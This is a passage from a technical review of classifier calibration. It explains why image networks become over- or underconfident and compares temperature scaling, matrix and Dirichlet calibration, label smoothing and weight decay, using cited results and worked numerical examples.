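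The fourth factor was weight decay, tested in a 110-layer ResNet. Increasing it kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay only for accuracy will therefore tend to leave it too low for good calibration. This result is the most direct support for the logit explanation, because weight decay limits the weight growth that the explanation depends on.

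Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", and they are right to be cautious. A deeper or wider network has more parameters than a smaller one, but it probably also reaches zero training error sooner and so spends more of a fixed number of epochs enlarging its logits. The sweeps can't show which of these differences causes the overconfidence. The comparison with LeNet, the well-calibrated five-layer network, can't show this either, because LeNet differs from the 110-layer ResNet in almost every respect, including its much lower accuracy.

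### Overconfidence in a small model

Bai and colleagues showed that a model can be overconfident even when it has far fewer parameters than training examples. They studied logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and turns it into the probability of one of two classes. The conditions were favourable, since the labels came from a logistic model with true weights w*, the number of examples n was much larger than the number of inputs d, and the training loss had a finite minimum.

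The fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, the ratio of the number of inputs to the number of examples. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and takes n and d to infinity together at a fixed ratio. In the classical theory, the number of inputs stays fixed as the number of examples grows, and the errors are about as likely to be positive as negative.

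The overconfidence depends on how the fitted weights ŵ differ from the true ones. When the model predicts p, the calibration gap is

p − E[σ( (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ · ‖w*‖ · Z )]

where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), θ is the angle between fitted and true weights, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, Z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over Z. Fitting partly follows chance patterns in the training labels, which makes the fitted weights too long and turns them away from the true direction. Both errors matter. The true score is on average closer to zero than the fitted one, and it also varies around that average, which lowers the expected probability further because the logistic function flattens out at high scores.

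Suppose the true weight vector has length 1, the fitted one has length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.85. When the model's confidence is 88%, its predicted class is correct about 79% of the time.

Bai and colleagues tested the result where the theory's assumptions don't hold by running logistic regression on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 inputs per image. The model was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on labels they had generated from a fitted logistic model. They also proved that the fitted model can be slightly underconfident if a particular curve replaces the logistic function, though in their simulations this happened only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

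So over-parameterisation isn't necessary for overconfidence, but it makes overconfidence worse in this setting, because with more inputs than examples the data are separable and the weights grow without limit. The proof covers only unregularised fitting, and Bai and colleagues note that a penalty on the weights generally reduces the calibration error.

### More parameters can also help

In the model that Bai and colleagues analyse, each input has one weight, so adding parameters means adding inputs, which makes the data more complicated. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) separates the two with a random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. Widening this network adds parameters without changing the inputs or the number of examples.

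As width increased with almost no regularisation, overconfidence peaked at the interpolation threshold, where the network first has enough parameters to fit every training label. At the peak, predictions made with 75% confidence were right half the time, the same as guessing. Adding parameters beyond the threshold improved calibration.

The effect of regularisation depended on what it was tuned for. When Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest test error, the corresponding peak in the error disappeared, but the peak in miscalibration remained and the network was still overconfident. When they chose the penalty that gave the lowest test loss, calibration was better, and the network went from overconfident to underconfident as its width increased. Dividing the logits by a fitted temperature also removed the peak in miscalibration.

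This seems to contradict the width sweep of Guo and colleagues, in which wider networks were worse calibrated, but the two settings are very different. In the random features experiment, the labels are so noisy that even a perfect classifier would be wrong a third of the time, and the first layer learns nothing from the data. For ordinary image classifiers, the trend measured in real networks is better evidence than this model. However, the model does show that adding parameters does not always make calibration worse.

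### The generalisation gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offer a way to reconcile most of these findings. They split the calibration error on test images into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

They report that the first part is usually close to zero throughout training for networks trained with cross-entropy, even while the networks still make many training errors. This is roughly what the equation for dL/ds predicts, since training removes any miscalibration that rescaling the margins could fix. They also find that the second part is never larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. If both claims hold, a network with similar training and test errors will be well calibrated, whatever its size.

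Their main experiment used CIFAR-5m, several million images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by a large network. The task was to tell cars from trucks. In one run, a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and doesn't rely on convolution, trained for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images. The other run differed only in that the network received new images in every epoch, so it could not lower its loss by memorising.

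When trained on repeated images, the network was well calibrated early on, with an ECE below 0.05 while its test error was still above 20%. Around the thousandth batch, it began to give most images a confidence of 0.9 or more. By batch 4,032, its training error and training ECE were nearly zero, and its test ECE had risen almost to its test error, as in the worked example at a margin of 8. When trained on new images, the network's test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05. Carrell and colleagues also trained the network on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and the final ECE increased linearly with the final test error.

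When network size was held constant, whether the network was overconfident depended on how many different images it was trained on. This is the clearest evidence that size is not the cause in itself. Size matters because it allows a network to fit its training set completely. The sweeps by Guo and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since they enlarged the networks while keeping the number of CIFAR images the same.

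The second claim is less informative for networks that have fitted their training set than for networks that still make training errors. Once a network has fitted its training set, its training error and training ECE are both about zero, so the claim reduces to test ECE being no larger than test error. That must be true of any network that is overconfident at every confidence level, because confidence can't exceed 1. The claim is also an observation, not a theorem, and Carrell and colleagues say that it can fail. They trained without data augmentation (random changes such as cropping), which most image classifiers use and which makes memorising harder.

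The mathematics of proper scoring rules supports the same conclusion. Minderer and colleagues note that minimising such a loss guarantees calibration only with unlimited data. Bai and colleagues cite the more practical result that a classifier's calibration error is at most on the order of the square root of its excess log loss, which is how far its loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Both losses are measured on new data. A network that never sees an image twice is in effect minimising its loss on new data, while a network on its hundredth pass through 10,000 images is minimising its loss on those images.

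### Architecture and pre-training

The 2017 findings that first drew attention to overconfidence came mostly from ResNets and similar designs, trained from scratch on the target data set. Many engineers now take a network pre-trained on a much larger collection and fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on their own images. The 2017 findings may not hold for these fine-tuned networks.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and related test sets. Several recent families combined high accuracy with good calibration, including vision transformers, MLP-Mixer (another design without convolutions) and BiT, a family of pre-trained ResNets. Within most families, larger networks had somewhat higher calibration error and lower classification error. But BiT networks of every size were less well calibrated than vision transformers of the same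 accuracy, so size could not explain the differences between families.

Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of pre-training data did not explain the differences in calibration between families of networks. They compared BiT networks pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For one of the smaller networks, the expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Longer pre-training made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. They speculate that architecture is important, since the two best-calibrated families do not use convolutions.

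The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the families also differ in how their developers trained them. The temperature correction also removes average overconfidence before the measurement. The three nearly equal figures for BiT therefore show that more pre-training data didn't change the miscalibration that remains after rescaling, but they don't show whether the raw networks were too confident.

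More recent measurements have found underconfidence. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet. The three older ones, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, broadly showed the familiar overconfidence. The three newer ones were systematically underconfident. These were ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and two transformers, BEiT and EVA, all pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, so if it was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 77%. The older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

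ConvNeXt is convolutional and has far more parameters than a CIFAR ResNet, so neither convolution nor size inevitably makes a network overconfident. Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes, which include the architecture, the pre-training data, the augmentation and the regularisation. When they fine-tuned networks on four medical data sets, the two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet. Calibration error also once again rose with classification error when they corrupted the images of skin lesions. Hekler and colleagues take this as a sign that the training method, especially pre-training on large amounts of similar data, matters more than the architecture.

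One cause is easier to identify in Asare's (2026) *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*. Asare fine-tuned six pre-trained networks, two of them convolutional, to sort brain scans into four classes. All six were underconfident on validation images. Calibration temperatures T between 0.58 and 0.64 corrected this, because a T below 1 enlarges the logits.

Asare trained the networks with label smoothing of 0.1. With four classes, this lowers the target for the true class from 1 to 0.925 and raises the target for each other class from 0 to 0.025. The training loss then has a finite optimum, at a margin of ln(0.925/0.025) ≈ 3.6 over each of the other classes, so a network that fits its training set perfectly will be 92.5% confident. But these networks were right on 98.4% to 99.4% of the validation images. If every image had the ideal smoothed logits, matching confidence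 to accuracy would take a T between about 0.59 and 0.70. The fitted values are close to this range, so label smoothing alone could account for most of the underconfidence. As before, the network's confidence approaches the value that minimises the training loss rather than its accuracy on new images, but label smoothing makes that value lower.

These two sets of measurements show that whether a network is overconfident or underconfident depends on how it was trained, so an engineer has to measure which it is. They don't establish that current image classifiers are underconfident in general. A large network is still likely to be overconfident if it was trained from scratch with cross-entropy and unsmoothed labels on a few tens of thousands of images, as the networks in most experiments on ensemble diversity were.

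### Checks for one's own network

A good first step is to run the trained network on its own training images, without augmentation, and compare confidence with accuracy. If both are close to 100% and a gap appears only on the validation images, the network fits the pattern that Carrell and colleagues describe, and the remedy is more data, stronger regularisation or a correction after training. If confidence on the training images is well below accuracy, something in the training is limiting it. Label smoothing of ε with K classes should cap confidence at 1 − ε + ε/K, so confidence close to that value suggests that smoothing is the cause.

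To test whether logit growth is responsible, an engineer can save the network every few epochs and record training accuracy, the average margin on training images, validation error and validation NLL. If it is, validation NLL should start to rise around the time training accuracy approaches 100%, while the margins keep increasing and validation error stays level or falls. If validation error also rises, the network is getting worse at classifying, not just more confident. The margins are a better guide than the size of the weights in earlier layers, because batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights before it.

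It also helps to split validation NLL into right and wrong predictions, as Mukhoti and colleagues did, but with a fixed set of images. Following the images that were wrong at both the start and the end of the period keeps the group from changing. If their loss climbs while the predicted class stays the same, the network is becoming more confident in the same mistakes.

Another test is to fit a calibration temperature T on part of the validation set, then measure the calibration error on the rest after dividing the logits by T. In the worked example, this rescaling removes the entire error. In a real network, any remaining error has a cause other than the overall scale of the logits, such as one group of classes being overconfident while another is underconfident.

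Separating the effect of size from that of data requires training the same network on a quarter, a half and all of the images, then training narrower and wider versions on all of them. If the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks as images are added and follows the difference between test and training error, incomplete generalisation is the likely cause. Networks of different widths should be compared at the same training NLL as well as after the same number of epochs. If a wider network is more overconfident after 200 epochs but not at equal training NLL, the reason is probably just that it has fitted the training images more closely. Each setting needs several random starts because results vary between them, in addition to the sampling error, which for 95% accuracy on 5,000 validation images is a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

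Finally, the gap may come from the test images rather than the network. Asare's networks scored 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points higher on validation images than on test images, because the validation images came from the same folder as the training images and the test folder had a different mix of sources. A network can be underconfident on the validation images and overconfident on the test images without any change in its logits. One can check for this by setting aside a random sample of the training images before training, then measuring the gap on both that sample and the test images. If the gap appears only on the test images, it makes sense to examine how the two sets differ before changing the network.

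## Correcting confidence after training with temperature scaling

If a network is overconfident because its logits are too large, an engineer can make them smaller after training. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, the calibration temperature T, in four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its parameters no longer change.
2. Run it on the validation images and save the logits and the true labels.
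3. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL on those images when one divides the saved logits by T before the softmax.
4. Divide the logits of every later image by the same T.

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it.

Temperature scaling also works when only the network's probabilities are available. Their logarithms differ from the logits by a constant for each image, which does not affect the softmax. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared scaling logits with scaling log-probabilities on image classifiers, and the Brier scores agreed to the fifth decimal place.

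### Finding the best temperature

The mathematics is simpler with β = 1/T. For an image with logits zₖ and true class y, the scaled probabilities are qₖ = exp(βzₖ) / Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ), and the loss and its first two derivatives are

ℓ(β) = log Σₖ exp(βzₖ) − βz_y

ℓ′(β) = Σₖ qₖzₖ − z_y

ℓ″(β) = Σₖ qₖzₖ² − (Σₖ qₖzₖ)²

The second derivative is the variance of the image's logits under the scaled probabilities, so it is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in β for every image, and so is its average over the validation set, which means that any local minimum a search finds is also the global minimum. The loss is not convex everywhere as a function of T, but it has the same single minimum.

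At that minimum the average slope is zero, which means that

average of z_y = average of Σₖ qₖzₖ

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is the average logit expected if the scaled probabilities were correct. If the expected logit is higher, the network is too confident and T should rise. The slope increases steadily with β, so bisection can find the optimum by halving the range of possible values at each step. Guo and colleagues also prove that temperature scaling gives the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out probabilities, of all the ways to assign probabilities that satisfy this equation.

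With two classes, the condition is that the average of m · (confidence − correct) is zero, where m is the margin between the logits. Training drives this average towards zero on the training images, and temperature scaling makes it zero on images the network wasn't trained on.

β has no finite optimum if the network classifies every validation image correctly. The true class then always has the highest logit, so the expected logit is always below it and the fitted T falls towards zero. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of smoothing to keep β finite.

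Code for fitting T can fail even though the problem is easy. The implementation that Guo and colleagues published had a convergence fault, which they fixed after Berta and colleagues reported it. Over 1,365 experiments on tabular data, the faulty version raised the test NLL by 0.028 on average, whereas bisection lowered it by 0.015. As a simple check, the validation NLL at the fitted T should never exceed either the validation NLL at T = 1 or log K, where K is the number of classes. The NLL approaches log K as T grows and the class probabilities become equal.

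### A worked example

Suppose an image has logits of 6, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. At T = 2 the logits become 3, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The odds of the first class against the second fall from about 55:1 to about 7:1, which is the square root of the original odds.

Suppose that 100 validation images all have these logits, and that the true class is the first for 84 of them, the second for 12 and the third for 4. The average true-class logit is 0.84 × 6 + 0.12 × 2 = 5.28. The expected logit is 5.91 at T = 1, which is too high, and 5.29 at T = 2, which is almost right. The best T is about 2.02, and it lowers the NLL from 0.74 at T = 1 to 0.53.

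Dividing all of an image's logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. The refinement loss of the full probabilities also stays the same, because one can recover the original probabilities from the scaled ones.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images gets the higher confidence. An image with logits 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.909 at T = 1, and one with logits 2.2, 0 and −20 has 0.900. At T = 2 their confidences are 0.691 and 0.750, so the order reverses. Someone who sends the least confident predictions to a human reviewer may therefore send a slightly different set after scaling.

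### Results on convolutional networks

Guo and colleagues compared several corrections on the same networks, using ECE with 15 bins. These are their results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Correction | ECE | Test error | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.498 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.044 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.049 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.438 |
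| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.207 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.564 |

Temperature scaling removed more than 90% of the measured expected calibration error (ECE). It did almost as well on the other CIFAR networks, leaving an ECE of 0.33% to 0.93% on CIFAR-10 and 0.96% to 2.32% on CIFAR-100. It helped least where there was little error to correct, and on a set of Reuters news articles the ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91%.

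Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, but here the multipliers came out nearly equal, so its solution was almost the same as that of temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues conclude that the miscalibration of these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". One would expect this if the main cause is that all the logits have grown together. They also found that the best T for a CIFAR-100 network kept rising during training.

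Histogram binning looks good on ECE alone, but it raised the error by seven percentage points and hardly lowered the NLL. It treats each class separately and gives the same probability to every image in a bin, so it discards differences between images that the network had ranked correctly. Berta and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in CalArena, where binning methods scored well on binned ECE but often made the Brier score worse. They therefore rank corrections by how much each lowers a proper score on test data. No correction can lower the refinement loss, so any fall in the score must come from better calibration, and the score also reflects any damage to the predictions.

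### Why matrix scaling made the network worse

Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K offsets. Temperature scaling is a special case, so matrix scaling's best fit to the validation images can't be worse. But with 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and the 5,000 validation images include only about 50 per class.

*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, points out that the map is equivalent to another fully connected layer. In effect, the engineer is training a new classifier on 5,000 examples, far fewer than the original training set, with the old network's logits as its inputs. The new classifier can learn chance patterns in the validation labels, which is why the test error rose by eleven percentage points. If it classifies all the validation images correctly, its logits can then grow without limit, as the old network's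 did in the original training, and the correction recreates the overconfidence it was meant to remove.

Two other results support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, where matrix scaling has only 110 parameters, it reduced the ECE of the same ResNet design from 4.6% to 1.0%. When Berta and colleagues fitted matrix scaling without any penalty to another 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the test NLL rose by 35, which only enormous logits can produce. It rose by only about 1 in Guo and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their fitting stopped earlier.

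An engineer can easily detect this kind of overfitting by holding back part of the validation set. When it occurs, the NLL on the images used for fitting is well below the NLL on the held-back images. With a single temperature, the two should be close.

### Maps with more parameters

The parametric maps form a series of increasing size. In the table, p is the vector of uncorrected probabilities, and a and b have one entry per class.

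| Map | Corrected probabilities | Parameters for 10 classes | Parameters for 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax(z/T) | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | softmax(a·z + b), class by class | 20 | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | softmax(Wz + b) | 110 | 10,100 |
| Dirichlet calibration | softmax(W log p + b) | 110 | 10,100 |

**Platt scaling** is the older two-class method on which these maps are based. It turns a logit z into the probability σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function. The multiplier a has the same role as 1/T, and the offset b makes the method useful when a network predicts one class too often. In CalArena's 13 two-class image experiments, Platt scaling ranked first when applied to the logits. Applying it to the probabilities instead, as the scikit-learn library does, made predictions worse in the benchmark's largest set of tabular experiments.

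**Isotonic regression** finds the step function that best fits the outcomes without ever lowering the corrected probability as the original one rises. It doesn't assume a formula for the correction. If predictions near 0.8 are right less often than those near 0.7, it merges the two groups and assigns both their combined accuracy. For more than two classes, one usually fits a separate function to each class and rescales the results to add up to 1.

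This flexibility can help when there are many validation images and the calibration error has an irregular shape, but the steps give identical probabilities to images that the network scored differently. Some classes can also get a probability of exactly zero, which makes the NLL infinite if one of them is the true class. In CalArena, a version that draws straight lines between the centres of the steps did better than the original. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compared isotonic regression with temperature scaling under four conditions on one data set. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model and lower when predictions are too extreme, was 0.76 to 0.95 with temperature scaling but only 0.14 to 0.27 with isotonic regression. One data set is weak evidence in general, but the result fits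 the usual concern that isotonic regression overfits.

*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduced **Dirichlet calibration**. The method assumes that, for images of any one class, the network's probability vectors follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the formula in the table. The formula can be useful even if the assumption is false, just as logistic regression can work on data that are not normally distributed.

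The map has as many parameters as matrix scaling, so Kull and colleagues penalise the offsets and the off-diagonal entries of W, which let one class's probability affect another's. They do not penalise the diagonal entries, which act like a separate temperature for each class. In a network that reads house numbers, one off-diagonal entry raised the probability of a 2 whenever the network gave a high probability to an 8. This led to 26 fewer confusions between the two digits. Maps with off-diagonal entries can therefore change the predicted class and so raise or lower accuracy.

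Kull and colleagues applied the same penalty to matrix scaling, which prevented the earlier failure. For their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the NLL was 1.694 without correction, 1.092 with temperature scaling, 1.096 with penalised Dirichlet calibration and 1.074 with penalised matrix scaling. They tested whether the off-diagonal entries mattered by setting them to zero after fitting. This made almost no difference in 6 of 14 networks and gave significantly worse results in the other 8. Guo and colleagues had predicted that a map with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small validation set even with regularisation. This prediction now looks too pessimistic, at least for 10,100 parameters, although the gain over a single temperature was small.

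**Structured matrix scaling**, which Berta and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls the extra parameters more carefully. It first applies temperature scaling to bring the logits of different networks to a common scale. It then fits a matrix that starts as the identity, with separate penalties on changes to the diagonal entries, the off-diagonal entries and the offsets. Each penalty weakens as the number of validation images grows and strengthens with the number of parameters in its group, so the result stays close to temperature scaling when there is little data.

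The next table gives the reduction in test NLL they measured on networks trained by Kull and colleagues. DenseNet is a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one temperature | CIFAR-10, structured matrix | CIFAR-100, one temperature | CIFAR-100, structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
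| ResNet-110 | 0.149 | 0.155 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.858 | 0.869 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.023 | 0.080 | 0.134 | 0.273 |

For the three large networks, one temperature achieves 95% to 99% of the richer map's improvement. For LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, it achieves 29% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on CIFAR-100. The richer map is thus most useful for LeNet, the least overconfident of the four. LeNet's logits were probably not much too large to begin with, so most of its calibration error was of a kind that rescaling can't correct.

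CalArena is the broadest comparison so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments. In its 20 multiclass image experiments, structured matrix scaling beat about 95% of the competing methods on average, while the uncorrected networks beat fewer than 20%. Ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration did little better than a single temperature across the whole benchmark. These scores reflect how often a method wins, not by how much, and the table above suggests that many of the wins over temperature scaling are small.

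The ranking was different on ImageNet, where a full matrix would need about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling, which despite its name corrects a single network, performed best in all or nearly all of the comparisons. It takes a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform distribution. The uniform part stops any class from getting a probability near zero, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

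*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) lists Gaussian processes and calibration trees among the many other calibration maps. In CalArena, however, general-purpose tree models usually performed worse than methods designed for calibration. For a large convolutional network, it makes sense to fit one temperature first, then try structured matrix scaling and keep it only if it lowers the NLL on images that neither fit has used.

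### Choosing the temperature differently

In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) choose T by matching average confidence to accuracy on the validation images instead of minimising NLL. Average confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as T rises, so exactly one T satisfies this condition for any network that is better than chance and makes some errors. Bisection finds this T just as easily.

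With two classes, ordinary temperature scaling makes the average of m · (confidence − correct) zero, where m is an image's margin. Expectation consistency instead makes the average of (confidence − correct) zero. This gives every image the same weight, so expectation consistency is less sensitive to a few mislabelled images with very large margins.

In practice the two methods usually agree. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Clarté and colleagues obtained a T of 1.73 by minimising NLL and 1.79 by matching confidence to accuracy (expectation consistency). The ECE fell from 14% to 2.6% with the first and 2.2% with the second, and the Brier scores were equal. They also analysed artificial data, on which expectation consistency did clearly better. If the two temperatures differ a lot for a real network, a single temperature probably doesn't describe its miscalibration well.

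The temperature can also vary between classes or images. Clarté and colleagues mention a method by Frenkel and Goldberger that fits one temperature per class by minimising validation ECE. Local temperature scaling, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes T a function of the input, so that a blurred picture can get a higher temperature than a sharp one. The predicted class still can't change as long as all the logits for one picture share the same T. But the function has its own parameters to fit, and the validation set must include enough pictures of each kind to estimate how confident the network should be on them. An engineer who suspects that daytime and night-time pictures, for example, need different temperatures can instead fit one for each and check on held-back images whether this lowers the NLL.

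### Errors that one temperature cannot correct

Suppose a network is 90% confident on every image, but is right 95% of the time when it predicts an animal and 85% of the time when it predicts a vehicle. If it predicts both equally often, its overall accuracy is 90% and its ECE is zero. Raising T would improve calibration on the vehicle predictions and worsen it on the animal predictions, and lowering T would do the reverse.

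Kull and colleagues tested the calibration of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. A statistical test at the 1% level did not reject the hypothesis that the network's confidence was calibrated, but the corresponding test for individual classes rejected calibration (p < 0.0001). The network still gave one class systematically too much probability and another too little. Signed gaps or reliability diagrams for each class can show this kind of failure even when the ordinary reliability diagram looks good. Vector scaling or structured matrix scaling may correct it.

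Calibration error can also differ by confidence level. Clarté and colleagues tested VGG19, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-100. Its ECE was 19.9% before correction and still 4.8% after they matched average confidence to accuracy on the validation images. Because this match removed the average gap, most of the remaining error probably came from overconfidence at some levels and underconfidence at others. On a reliability diagram, the corrected curve would then cross the diagonal instead of lying along it. A more flexible calibration map is worth trying in such cases if there are enough validation images to fit it.

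Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove a more basic limit on temperature scaling. They consider overlapping classes, where some inputs could belong to either of two classes, such as a picture too blurred to tell a cat from a dog. They assume that the network has fitted every training label with a wide margin, gives roughly equal logits to all the other classes, and has logits that change little near a training image.

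For inputs close to a blurred picture labelled "cat", such a network gives a high logit to cat and treats dog much like truck. The right correction would move probability from cat to dog, but a higher temperature spreads it over all the other classes. Chidambaram and Ge prove that when the classes overlap substantially, the average error of the scaled probabilities, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ones, is at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of classes. This holds even for the best temperature, chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. The error of uniform guessing grows at the same rate.

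Temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence in its top class and still leave the other probabilities wrong. Suppose that, with 100 classes, a blurred picture is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the network gives a high logit to cat and equal logits to the other 99 classes. The best T for such pictures gives cat a probability of 0.5 and each other class about 0.005. The confidence is right, so the ECE is zero, but dog has about a hundredth of the probability it should have. NLL and classwise measures detect this error. The NLL is 2.99, whereas correct probabilities would give 0.69. The error would also matter if a student network were trained on these probabilities.

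This problem is probably milder in real networks than the theorem implies. Real networks do have the wide margins it assumes. Chidambaram and Ge trained a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and found that the highest logit on training images averaged 14.6 and the second highest 0.4. But the assumption that the other classes get roughly equal logits seems too strict. Trained networks give classes similar to the correct one higher probabilities than unrelated classes, which is partly why distillation works.

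Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are weaker evidence than their proof. To create overlaps, they paired the classes of CIFAR-10 and gave some training images in each class the label of its partner. With half the labels changed, the test NLL after temperature scaling was 5.95. A very large T gives every class a probability of 0.1, which guarantees an NLL of 2.30 on any images, and a properly fitted T should do at least about as well. In their artificial two-class problem with the most overlap, the NLL was 4.30, whereas a very large T would have given 0.69. They based their implementation on Guo and colleagues' code, so the convergence fault later found in that code may explain these high NLLs. The figures therefore don't show how well the best temperature would have worked. Chidambaram and Ge also show that changing the training itself can avoid the failure their theory predicts.

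### How many validation images are enough

Fitting a single temperature requires few validation images, but with too few the estimate is noisy. If temperature scaling is the right correction, the standard error of 1/T is about 1/√(nV), where n is the number of validation images and V (ℓ″ in the derivation above) is the average variance of their logits under the scaled probabilities.

For images like those in the worked example, V is about 2.8 at T = 2. With 100 validation images, the 95% interval for T runs from about 1.6 to 2.6, and the corrected confidence ranges from 0.76 to 0.90. With 5,000 images, the interval for T narrows to about 1.94 to 2.07, and the confidence to between 0.83 and 0.85. The usual CIFAR validation set is therefore large enough to fit one temperature, but much less adequate for fitting a separate one for each CIFAR-100 class, which has only about 50 validation images.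 Refitting T on many random resamples of the validation set shows how uncertain T is in a given case.

A large validation set can still give the wrong T if its images are too easy for the network. The worst mistake is to fit T on the training images. If the network has memorised them, the fitted T will be close to 1 or below it, and the overconfidence on new images will remain or get worse. Using the validation images to choose among many networks is a milder mistake. The chosen network's accuracy is then slightly higher on those images than on new ones, which makes T slightly too low. In both cases the signed gap is near zero on the images used for fitting but positive on new images from the same source.

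## Changing the training to limit overconfidence

An engineer can try to keep a network's logits from growing so large during training, rather than shrinking them afterwards, by changing the loss, the labels, the images or the length of training. Most such changes bring the network's raw confidence closer to its accuracy. But fitting a calibration temperature takes almost no computation, so it is fairer to compare networks after each has had one fitted, and much of the advantage then disappears.

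### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the average cross-entropy L:

L + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

where w is the vector of weights and λ sets the strength. Once a network has fitted its training set, its margins stop growing where a further fall in cross-entropy would be smaller than the rise in the penalty. For a two-class model whose margin m equals its single weight, this happens when 1/(1 + eᵐ) = λm. A λ of 0.022 stops the margin at 2.75, the ideal value for the earlier example of a network with 94% test accuracy. A λ of 0.00004 lets it reach 8.

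The λ that gives the best calibration is usually not the one that gives the best classifier. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, derived this for logistic regression on two normally distributed classes. In one case, with half as many input features as examples, the calibration and refinement losses reached their minima at different values of λ. Choosing λ to minimise refinement loss alone and then rescaling the weights lowered cross-entropy by 2% compared with choosing λ to minimise the total loss. In other problems they examined, the reduction was as high as 25%.

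### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the target yₖ, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with (1 − ε)yₖ + ε/K, where K is the number of classes. As *Selective Learning* (2024) notes, the loss then splits into two parts:

(1 − ε) · CE(y, p) + ε · CE(u, p)

where p is the network's output and u gives every class a probability of 1/K. The second part grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, so infinite logits are no longer optimal. The best margin over each wrong class is ln((1 − ε + ε/K)/(ε/K)), which is about 7.6 for 100 classes and ε = 0.05.

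Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared smoothing with temperature scaling. The figures are ECEs:

| Network and data | Neither | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and about half on ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues did little tuning of the smoothing strength ε. Temperature scaling with a single temperature did slightly better on CIFAR-100 and clearly better on ImageNet.

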